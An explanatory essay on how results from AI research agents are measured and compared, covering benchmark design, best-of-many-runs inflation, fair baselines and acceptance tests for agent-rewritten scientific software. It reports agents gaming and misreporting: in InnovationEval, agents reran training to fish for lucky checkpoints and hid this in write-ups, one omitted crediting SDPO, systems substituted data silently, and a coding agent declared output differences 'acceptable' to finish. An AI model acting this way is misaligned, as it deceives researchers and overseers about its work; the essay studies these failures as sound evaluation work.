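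### One benchmark or several

Anthropic's alignment researchers have made a more controlled comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods that reduce a specific fault in a small model, such as deception or flattery. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

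closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by finding a weakness in one test. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

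Chen and colleagues then gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, which the agents had not optimised for, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The same happened with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark and made progress on it, but on average their winning methods barely changed the results on the others.

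The jailbreak experiment also shows how specialist knowledge can improve a measure. The easiest way to score well on a test of refusing harmful requests is to refuse nearly everything. The researchers anticipated this and set a rule that rejected models for refusing harmless requests. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. Across the teams, some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Without the rule, the agents' best-scoring methods would have included models of little use.

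Even with several benchmarks, most of the benefit came early. The researchers audited four methods from different points on the prompt-injection leaderboard, using simulated conversations rated from 1 (safe) to 10. The untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly by relying on lucky scores, and none of these were among the reported results.

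Whether a gain is real also depends on how widely the result has to hold. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly supervised strong one. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Both scores came from test data not used in training, and the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the team tried another of the top methods on a production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects that its implementation was partly to blame, but also observes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular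 data and models they were developed on.

### A right-looking result with the wrong explanation

An agent can also choose a measure that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this in particle physics. The agents had a simulation of a light detector in ice and had to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of their light. They needed an observable, a quantity calculated from the data that differs between the two particles.

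Physicists already have a good measure for telling muons from electrons, which is the share of an event's light that arrives within roughly one nanosecond of the first photon. This share is higher for muons because a muon travels in a straight line, and a short stretch of its track sends a sharp burst of light to the detector. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

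Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven of the 28, the agent reported a result that held up at the distances it offered as evidence, but gave an explanation that contradicted its own data or was broader than the data supported.

| What the agents received | Claude episodes with a wrong explanation | Gemini episodes with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
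| The question alone | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step review procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the good observable | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A partly false hint | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three Claude agents that went wrong when given only the question made the same mistake. They realised that early light mattered, but defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres from the detector this separated the particles well, with an average of 0.92 of the light counted as early for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents took this to mean that electrons produce the sharper burst. But electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretch the time range and most of the light falls in its first quarter. When Eulig recalculated the share with a fixed one-nanosecond window, the order reversed, to 0.37 for muons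 and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons, the agents' measure did not separate the two particles.

All three agents would pass a test that scores only the outcome at 10 metres, because their observable does separate the particles at that distance. The score would not show that the observable is tracking the number of photons. The agents' explanation of why the method works was therefore wrong, which matters to a physicist who relies on it to decide where else the method will work. The agents noticed and reported that the separation faded with distance, but this did not correct their explanation.

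Agents that caught an error in a hint could still make their own. All five Claude agents that received the partly false hint checked it against the data and rejected the false part. One of them then chose a different observable, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by claiming that geometry gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres.

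Under the review procedure, four of the five Claude agents gave up on timing and chose measures such as the number of photons. They avoided a false explanation partly by moving away from the question, which makes the procedure less of a remedy than it appears. When Claude agents received the formula, all five used it correctly, so the difficulty lay in choosing the observable, not in computing it.

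Eulig proposes a check that takes little work, which is to turn the agent's explanation into a prediction for a neighbouring condition, such as another distance, and see whether it holds. This caught four of the seven cases. The other three required recalculating the good observable, which is possible only when somebody already knows what it is. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their success is weak evidence of how many new errors they would catch. The study shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is, because it covers a single simulation, one person did the classifying, and the models are now old.

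### When the measure is nearly the aim

Sometimes the measure is very close to the aim. If a researcher wants a program to produce the same output sooner, a version that takes half the time is a real improvement, and agents have achieved such gains in research software. Timing varies from run to run, but repeated measurement reduces that error, and an agent has few ways to increase it without cheating.

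A condition on the largest error within the agent's reach separates this case from the others. Let ε be that error, so that every candidate the agent could submit has a score M within ε of its true value U. The candidate with the highest score then has a true value at most 2ε below the best available, because its true value is at least its score minus ε, its score is at least that of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's score is at least its own true value minus ε. Optimising the measure is safe when 2ε is small compared with the improvement the researcher is looking for.

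A measure can correlate well with the aim and still fail this condition. In the example with the bug, the measure is informative for 999 candidates in a thousand, but ε is at least 10. Runtime has a small ε only if the check on the output covers the inputs that researchers will use. If it covers just a few, a program could store the answers for those inputs and look extremely fast. Adding benchmarks, a rule against excessive refusal or a test at another distance reduces ε by ruling out candidates whose scores are badly wrong. Someone has to know which errors to look for, and that knowledge is often part of the field's unwritten standards.

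A sound measure doesn't guarantee progress. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5 the datasets, measures and baselines from five published papers, and the agent beat the baselines in one of 15 runs. Newer agents do much better on tasks of this kind, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify.

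For many research questions, nobody can put a limit on ε because there is no agreed way to observe the true value, even afterwards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that this is true of much alignment research, and that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of whether an AI system is safe without intending to deceive.

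## Making a comparison fair

A measure gives a researcher one number, and a claim that one method is better than another needs at least two. When somebody reports that a new training method raises a small model's accuracy by a point, readers credit the point to the method. But the difference between two scores can have other sources:

observed gain = effect of the method + effect of everything else that differed

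In a fair comparison, the second term is close to zero. Researchers can rarely measure it directly, so they try to hold everything else equal. A specialist knows from experience which conditions tend to differ by accident.

### What has to be equal

The baseline should be the best method that people would otherwise use. Suppose a standard method reached 68% when it was first published, and small refinements have since brought it to 70%. A new method that also reaches 70% beats the published result by two points but does not improve on current practice. An agent that takes its baseline from the best-known paper can report a two-point improvement without intending to mislead.

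Both methods also need equally careful tuning. Suppose the old and new methods are equally good, and each has an accuracy of 70 − 4d² percent, where d is how far the learning rate is from its best value, in factors of ten. A researcher tries many learning rates to find the best one for the new method, but copies the old method's learning rate from a script where it is about three times too high (d = 0.5). The new method scores 70% and the old one 69%. Much of the claimed speedup over AdamW came from this kind of unequal tuning.

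Extra data has a similar effect. On many tasks the error rate falls slowly and steadily as the training set grows. If each doubling cuts the error by 7%, doubling the data takes a new method from 30% error to about 28%, but the old method would have gained the same two points from the same data. Extra data is easy to miss when it was used to train a component of the method, such as a text encoder that another group trained on a far larger collection.

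Computing time can be unequal even when both methods train for the same number of steps. If each step of the new method takes twice as long, it uses twice the compute, and the baseline might have caught up if it had been given the same amount.

The test data must also play no part in development, because a method can score well by chance on a particular set of questions. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the random choice of questions alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If a researcher tries twenty equally good variants on those questions and their errors are independent, the top one will on average score 2.7 points above its true accuracy. Real variants get many of the same questions wrong, so the inflation is usually smaller. Running each variant more times doesn't remove it, because every run uses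 the same questions.

These errors tend to favour the new method. Researchers look for a bug or a better setting when its score is disappointing, and start writing once the score is good, usually without rechecking the baseline.

### The best of twenty runs

Both methods also need the same number of attempts, because reporting the best of many runs inflates the result. Suppose two training methods are identical, and each averages 70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs because of the random seed. If a researcher runs the "new" method 20 times and compares the best run with a single run of the baseline, the new method will probably look better.

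The baseline run has an expected score of 70%. For the best of n runs, measure each score in standard deviations from the average and assume a normal distribution. The chance that all n runs fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that one run does. The expected value of the highest is therefore

E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself. For 20 runs this comes to 1.87 standard deviations, so the expected false gain is 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 points.

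| Runs of the new method | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected false gain, in points | Chance that the new method appears better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% |

The figures in the last column don't assume a normal distribution. If one method gets 20 runs, the baseline gets one, and the two methods are equally good, the baseline run will be the best of the 21 only one time in 21. Just three attempts produce nearly half the false gain that twenty do. In the small-model example, the agent that ran thirty seeds and reported 71.2% probably had a method that averages about 70.2%, if its runs vary as much as these.

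Reporting the best of 20 runs for both methods would remove the bias here, but only because the two methods vary equally. If the new method varied more, with a standard deviation of 1 point and the same average as the baseline, its best run would still beat the baseline's best by an expected 0.93 points, whereas the expected difference between their averages would be zero.

The remedy costs no more than the error. Ten runs of each method make 20 in all, one fewer than before. The expected difference between the two averages is zero, and its standard error is

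σ · √(2/n) = 0.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.22 points,

so a false gain of 0.93 would be more than four standard errors from zero and would almost never occur. Finding a real but small gain takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 16 runs of each method.

If the researcher first has to choose among twenty variants, they should use a validation set, which is data set aside for such choices. They then rerun the chosen variant and the baseline with new seeds and score both on unused test data. The chosen variant's earlier scores don't count, because they were used to choose it.

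Picking the best of twenty runs is fine if the aim is to obtain one good model. A company can release that model if fresh data confirm its quality. But it is a mistake to credit the method for a lucky run, because the next person to use the method can expect only an average one.

### InnovationEval

Two recent frontier models made this error in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recently published one. The models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training shapes a language model's abilities after it has learned from a large body of text.

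Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method as the baseline, and instructions to develop a new post-training technique that scored higher. The agents had to come up with the ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then calculated how much of SDPO's gain over the baseline each agent had matched.

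Both agents reported improvements. When they struggled to make progress, they reran training with almost no changes so that random variation would eventually produce a better-looking result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, because both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

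After Epoch's corrections, nothing remained of Fable 5's improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the share fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol knew about. The write-ups described the agents' mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work behind those mechanisms. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups left out what a reader most needed to know, though they weren't directly untrue.

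By the time Epoch finished its analysis, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative results, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Fable 5 fell short of the paper's result even when Epoch gave it the text. Poor choices of goal therefore don't fully explain the failure to match SDPO, since carrying out the idea is also difficult.

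The comparison between agents and people is not quite equal either. SDPO is a published success, and many ideas that other researchers tried around the same time will have failed and gone unpublished. Comparing two agents with it is like comparing one baseline run with the best of many. Epoch has also tested only one innovation so far. For both reasons, the 15% figure is weak evidence of how agents compare with a typical research team. The hidden reruns, however, would mislead a reader whatever the agents were compared with.

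### Four controlled tests of older systems

In a real project it is hard to tell an unfair comparison from an unlucky one, because nobody knows what the right answer is. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, invented a task to avoid this problem. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The task could not have been in any model's training data, and the researchers controlled the data, the difficulty and the noise.

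They gave the task to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. A paper by The AI Scientist v2 had passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the tests show how to distinguish faults that look alike from the outside.

In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets that differed only in difficulty. It was shown a random five-letter name and the best previous score for each dataset. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list, whatever the order, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The chance of picking those four at random is 1 in 4,845. It did much the same when Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores. Without the scores, The AI Scientist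 v2 spread its choices fairly evenly, with 18.0% coming from the easiest fifth of the datasets. With the scores, that share rose to 47.1%.

Easy datasets raise a method's accuracy, but they don't necessarily raise its advantage over the baseline, because the baseline's accuracy rises too. The more serious problem is that readers will assume the four datasets represent the task, although neither system chose them to be representative.

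To test whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a method that finds the hidden rule scores only 70%, so a much higher score shows that something improper has happened. Neither system had looked at the test labels. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and reported accuracies of 80.3%, 97.5% and, in three runs, 100%. Agent Laboratory also substituted data in this way in two of its 20 runs. Some of the resulting papers gave no indication of this, so a reader would have compared a score on one dataset with a baseline from another.

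For the test of measures, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy:

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢ · correctᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here correctᵢ is 1 if the system labels row i correctly and 0 otherwise. In one version cᵢ is the number of different shapes in the row, and in the other it is the number of different colours. The researchers could make either version the lower of the two by corrupting particular test labels. A system that reported only the higher one would be choosing its measure after seeing the results.

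Neither system showed that pattern. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less flattering. When they listed the colour version first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as the training loss, which doesn't measure performance on new data. These choices were arbitrary rather than dishonest, and arbitrary choices don't consistently favour the new method.

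The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. Both systems run many experiments and use a language model to pick the one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores but kept the training and validation scores unchanged, so the experiment with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before.

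| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Much of the fault lay in the harness, which passed the test scores to the selection step. A developer could prevent this without improving the model, by withholding those scores until the system has made its choice.

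Readers of the finished papers would seldom have noticed these faults. Luo and colleagues asked a Gemini model to detect the four faults in a balanced set of projects, some of which had the fault planted by hand. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The share of post-hoc selection cases it found rose from 32% to 67%, but it still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. A paper that reports one run looks the same whether there was one run or twenty, so a comparison is easier to check when the agent must provide a record of everything it tried.

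### What newer agents do about noise

More capable agents produce gains that hold up when measured again. METR gave six models the version of the nanoGPT speedrun that aims to cut training time. They started from an already highly optimised record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and the model itself. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Such small improvements are easy to confuse with luck, so it took careful checking to tell the two pairs of models apart.

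Some agents now do part of that checking themselves. In a larger set of speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect gave agents an estimate of the run-to-run noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of relying on the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a run with the same seed gives a slightly different result, because GPUs don't perform their calculations in exactly the same way each time. The company had deliberately left this out of the instructions.

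This second kind of noise is much smaller, which makes a more sensitive comparison possible. If two recipes run on the same seed, some of the luck is common to both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and ρ the correlation between the two recipes' scores on a shared seed. The variance of the difference is then

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

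If each run's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points (σ = 0.5), the difference between two runs on separate seeds (ρ = 0) has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If sharing a seed gives a correlation of 0.96, that standard deviation drops to 0.14, and one pair of runs is as informative as 25 pairs on separate seeds. Several models redesigned how they screened ideas to use shared seeds. The method works best for small changes, because the same seed won't affect two very different recipes in the same way. An improvement may also be specific to one seed, so the final result still needs to be tested on several.

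A researcher would be pleased to see a student work this out unprompted. Claude Fable models were among the leaders in these experiments, yet one of them fished for checkpoints in InnovationEval. Most likely, the tasks rewarded different uses of the same knowledge. The speedrun's rules require a result to be clearly distinguishable from noise, so an agent that mistakes luck for progress wastes its budget. In InnovationEval the agents had run out of ideas, and exploiting noise was the easiest way left to raise the score. An agent has to understand run-to-run variation to exploit it, so a test of that understanding would not predict whether the agent will guard against noise or exploit it.

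### Weak baselines in published research

There is good evidence that people make unfair comparisons too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of flowing liquids and gases. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so a learned solver is meant to reach a sufficiently accurate answer faster. Of the 76 reviewed articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) compared the new solver with a weak baseline.

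They ask that a comparison hold either accuracy or running time equal, and that the standard method be an efficient one for the problem. A numerical solver divides a two-dimensional flow into a grid and advances it in small time steps. Making the grid four times coarser in each direction also allows time steps four times as long, so the amount of computation falls by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Suppose, as an invented example, that a learned solver runs ten times faster than the fine-grid solver but is only as accurate as the coarse-grid one. Its developers could report a tenfold speedup, although it is more than six times slower than the coarse-grid solver, which is equally accurate.

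McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers in this area widely under-report negative results. They attribute both problems largely to researchers' freedom in designing and reporting studies, and to a preference for positive findings. These problems can arise without anyone lying. For example, a machine-learning specialist may not know which numerical method a fluid dynamicist would use.

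Their result also makes agents harder to judge, because what specialists publish can fall short of what they would require if asked. An agent that learned research from papers like these would have learned to use weak baselines. If it compared a learned solver with a slow one, it would be doing what is common in the field, even though specialists would ask for a stronger comparison. Imitation seems a plausible explanation for some faults, such as choosing benchmarks with high previous scores. But an agent could hardly have learned from published papers to report results on one dataset when the code used another, because those papers describe only the stated data.

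In other respects, agents do better than the literature. Agents in the 936-agent experiment reported failures freely, and Times Higher Education quotes one that publicly withdrew its main claim under the words "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". But the serious faults that the agents' own journal found were in the code, not the text. Agents therefore match or exceed common human practice in habits that show in the text, but more often fall below it in the parts of the work that readers don't see.

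The objection also leaves out speed. As Luo and colleagues point out, an agent can go through many candidates quickly and keep the most favourable. In the example above, a doctoral student who reports the best of three runs has an expected false gain of 0.42 points, while an agent with enough computing time to report the best of a hundred has an expected false gain of 1.25 points. Human researchers make different mistakes, but many laboratories use the same few models, so the same flawed practice can appear in all of them at once.

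The agents seem able to make fair comparisons when somebody asks for them. In the shadow evaluations, the personas agent knew how to run an equal-budget comparison but was ready to publish without it until its AI reviewer objected.

### Equal in what?

Specialists who agree that a comparison should be fair can still disagree about what should be equal. Suppose one run of a new method takes two hours and one run of the baseline takes one. If each method gets 20 hours for tuning, the researcher can try ten configurations of the new method and 20 of the baseline, and the baseline may win because it had more attempts. If each gets 20 attempts, the new method uses twice the compute. An equal number of attempts also favours the method with fewer settings to tune, because trying five values of one setting takes five runs, while trying every combination of five values for four settings takes 625.

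Giving an old method and a new one equal tuning time in a study still favors the old one, because other people have already spent years tuning it. Its default settings may already be close to the best, while the new method starts from a guess. There is no good way to count those earlier hours.

The right choice depends on the question. An engineer who will train one model on a fixed budget needs to know which method does best when that budget must also cover tuning. A laboratory that will reuse the same settings in a thousand later runs can almost ignore the effort of finding them, and should compare both methods at their best. An agent told only to compare two methods has to infer which question the researcher has in mind, or ask.

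Comparing methods by training steps and by training time can give opposite answers. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Claude Fable sped up the training of a program that sorts small pictures into categories. Fable started the training with pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels and switched to the full 32 × 32 later. Smaller pictures carry less information, so the program needs slightly more passes through the data to reach the required 94% accuracy, but each early step takes much less time and the whole run finishes sooner. Anyone comparing the methods at an equal number of passes would have rejected a real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method in InnovationEval had the reverse problem, since it looked much better before anyone accounted for its slower training.

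One solution is to report the comparison under several kinds of budget. Prime Intellect compared each model's best run given the same amount of time, the same number of experiments and the same amount of text written by the model. Fable and Claude Opus 5 led on all three, so their lead doesn't depend on which of these budgets is used. But the comparison is fair only if the models had similar numbers of runs, because picking the best of many runs inflates results for models, as it does for training methods.

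Another way to make a comparison fair is to convert every cost into money. METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, the cost at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper option only below that amount. The cost covers human labour, computing time for experiments and running the model. The estimates for the six models in the speedrun test ranged from $0 to $3,300.

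Measuring human and AI work in the same unit makes the assumptions visible, but the comparison still depends on an accurate baseline. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. According to The Decoder, the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Counting only the hours behind successful ideas would make people look much cheaper than they are, just as reporting only the best run makes a method look better than it is. METR sees the same bias in existing accounts of AI's contribution to AI research, where successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

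## Acceptance tests for scientific software

Someone who rewrites a research program hopes the new version will run faster or be easier to maintain but otherwise behave the same, whereas a researcher who compares two training methods hopes to find a difference. The old program is the baseline, and the acceptance rule must specify which differences in the output would matter.

Scientists use four main rules to compare the output of two programs. The strictest requires every output file to be byte-identical. A looser rule accepts numbers that agree within a tolerance. Another compares only selected quantities, such as averages. The loosest requires only that a scientist would reach the same conclusions with either program.

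*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a field report OpenAI published with academic and industrial partners in July 2026, collects eight cases in which these choices came up. Eight groups, most in genomics, describe how they used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software.

### Identical output

A test that requires byte-identical output suits a deterministic program whose users want only its speed to change. The new program must match the old one exactly on every input tested, including any bugs that affect the output. The test also rejects harmless differences. Computers round after each addition, so in standard double-precision arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A rewrite that adds the same numbers in a different order, perhaps to share the work between processors, could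 fail for that reason alone.

HI.SIM, a program that simulates the output of DNA sequencing machines, met this rule. Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2, and later GPT-5.6, to find ways to speed it up. The agents removed repeated divisions, copied memory in blocks and combined many small writes into fewer large ones. Running time fell by 31% over four workloads, and the output stayed identical. Ho did little beyond writing the prompt, and the agent built the workloads and checks itself.

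The project was unusually easy to check. The original program supplied the right answer for any input, so the agent could make as many test cases as it needed. A single different byte meant failure, so the rule needed no interpretation. The edits were small enough to test one at a time. A simulator also avoids most of the irregular instrument files that caused trouble in other projects.

But someone still has to choose the inputs. The agent gave all four workloads the same average read length (a read is a stretch of sequence from the machine) and error rate, so identical output on those workloads doesn't guarantee identical output for a much noisier machine. The rule also ruled out other random-number generators the agent looked into, which could have produced equally realistic reads, but not the same ones.

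An exact rule makes success easy to judge, even if the task is hard. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code and match the original output exactly. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model solved 56% of the tasks overall, but no model solved any of the largest ones. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

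### Agreement within a tolerance

A tolerance suits a calculation that moves to new hardware or a new software library, where rounding will differ slightly. A common form of the rule is

|new − old| ≤ a + r · |old|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. It lets through small errors that all point the same way, and small errors near a threshold. If a study counts a gene as significant when p < 0.05, a change from 0.0499 to 0.0501 takes that gene off the list.

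MHCflurry, which predicts the protein fragments that immune cells can recognise, depended on an ageing neural-network library. Its developers had Claude Code and Codex move it to another library, PyTorch, and required both versions to give almost equal predictions for 315 test combinations. Both versions used the same trained weights, because retraining would have added random variation that could have hidden small mistakes in the new code. Networks that looked the same gave different answers at first, partly because the two libraries had different default settings. The agents reviewed each other's code, but making the predictions agree still took a good deal of human questioning.

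In another of the eight projects, the agent tried to set the tolerance itself. Philip Ewels of the company Seqera used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA sequencing into one program, RustQC. RustQC cut the running time on a dataset of about 186 million reads from 15 hours 34 minutes to about 15 minutes. The initial work took days, and matching the original tools' output took another month. The agent nearly always detected the small remaining differences in numbers and formatting, but it would declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish.

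The agent had in effect replaced a strict rule with the loosest one. It may have been right that some of the differences would never change a conclusion. But hundreds of organisations have built the old tools' output into their own checks, and laboratories need to compare new results with earlier ones. A shift too small to affect any single study could look like a biological difference between samples processed before and after the switch.

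To check the agent's output, Ewels ran the standard pipeline once with the old tools and once with RustQC, and an automatic comparison flagged any change in a value, column, header or filename. Ewels never let the agent decide whether its output was correct. Many unusual cases appeared only in real datasets of realistic size.

### Agreement on selected quantities

It makes sense to compare only part of a program's output if the rest is random or users don't need it. The test will then miss any errors in the part it doesn't compare.

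STAR is a widely used program that finds where in the genome each RNA read came from. Its developer seems to have stopped maintaining it, so James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and several colleagues used Claude Code to rewrite more than 20,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. The new program, rustar-aligner, agrees with STAR on 99.815% of single-end reads and 99.883% of paired-end reads, which come from both ends of a DNA fragment.

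Those figures come from 10,000 yeast reads and cover five properties of each alignment: its position, how its letters line up with the genome, a confidence score, the number of places where the read fits, and whether the two ends form a proper pair. If a read fits several places equally well, STAR picks one at random, and the team left out disagreements that arose this way.

Trials in nf-core/rnaseq, a popular analysis pipeline, revealed faults that those five properties didn't cover. The rewrite added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average. It also miscounted unmapped reads and dropped information that another program needs to estimate gene activity. Even at 99.883% agreement, a dataset of 186 million reads would contain about 220,000 disagreements. The disagreement rate may be higher for human data, because human genes have far more introns, the stretches that are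 cut out of RNA and that an aligner has to skip.

The agents stalled at around 90% agreement. Several bugs offset one another, so fixing one lowered agreement and the agent undid the fix. For example, if one bug adds a point to an alignment's score and another subtracts one, fixing only one of them makes the results worse. In another case, an agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than". The difference matters only in a tie and was almost invisible in the output.

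People got the project moving again by letting the agent add debugging messages to STAR's own code, so that it could follow a single read through both programs and find where they diverged. They also let agreement with STAR fall for a while as the agent removed the bugs one by one. Agreement was a sensible test for accepting the finished program, but a poor guide to whether each step was an improvement.

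Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI chose a single quantity for testing versions of hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from overlapping reads. Requiring byte-identical output seemed too strict, and fully evaluating an assembly too complicated, so Shringarpure used a proxy suggested by the computer scientist Gene Myers. The proxy is based on the order in which the assembly places the reads, and the true order is known for simulated reads. Shringarpure fixed the threshold in advance and discarded any version whose result differed from the original program's by more than 10⁻¹².

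A threshold that nobody can adjust later is useful because an agent can easily gain speed by sacrificing quality. The model's early proposals included running fewer rounds of error correction and fixing the size of data structures to suit the small test dataset. The best version that met the threshold cut the running time by 25.1% on a larger simulated genome and by 14.7% on real reads from human chromosome 20.

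The proxy doesn't measure whether the bases are correct. An assembly can put every read in the right order and still contain wrong bases, and read correction was one of the steps the agent sped up. On the human data, the number of overlaps between reads differed by only 43 in 10.77 million, which makes a serious fault unlikely but does not rule one out.

### When the averages agree

Statistical software shows particularly well what a chosen quantity can miss. The package bayesm fits models by drawing thousands of random values from the posterior, the distribution of plausible values for an unknown quantity given the data. Two correct programs will produce different draws. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package, and compared the averages of the draws:

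gap = |mean_new − mean_old| / SD_old

Here SD_old is the standard deviation of the old program's posterior, and a gap above 0.25 counted as a failure. If the posterior is normal and the gap is 0.25, the new program's 95% interval still covers about 94% of the old posterior. But the gap measures only the difference in averages, so a faulty program with the right average and half the right standard deviation would have a gap of zero, although its "95%" interval would cover only 67% of the old posterior.

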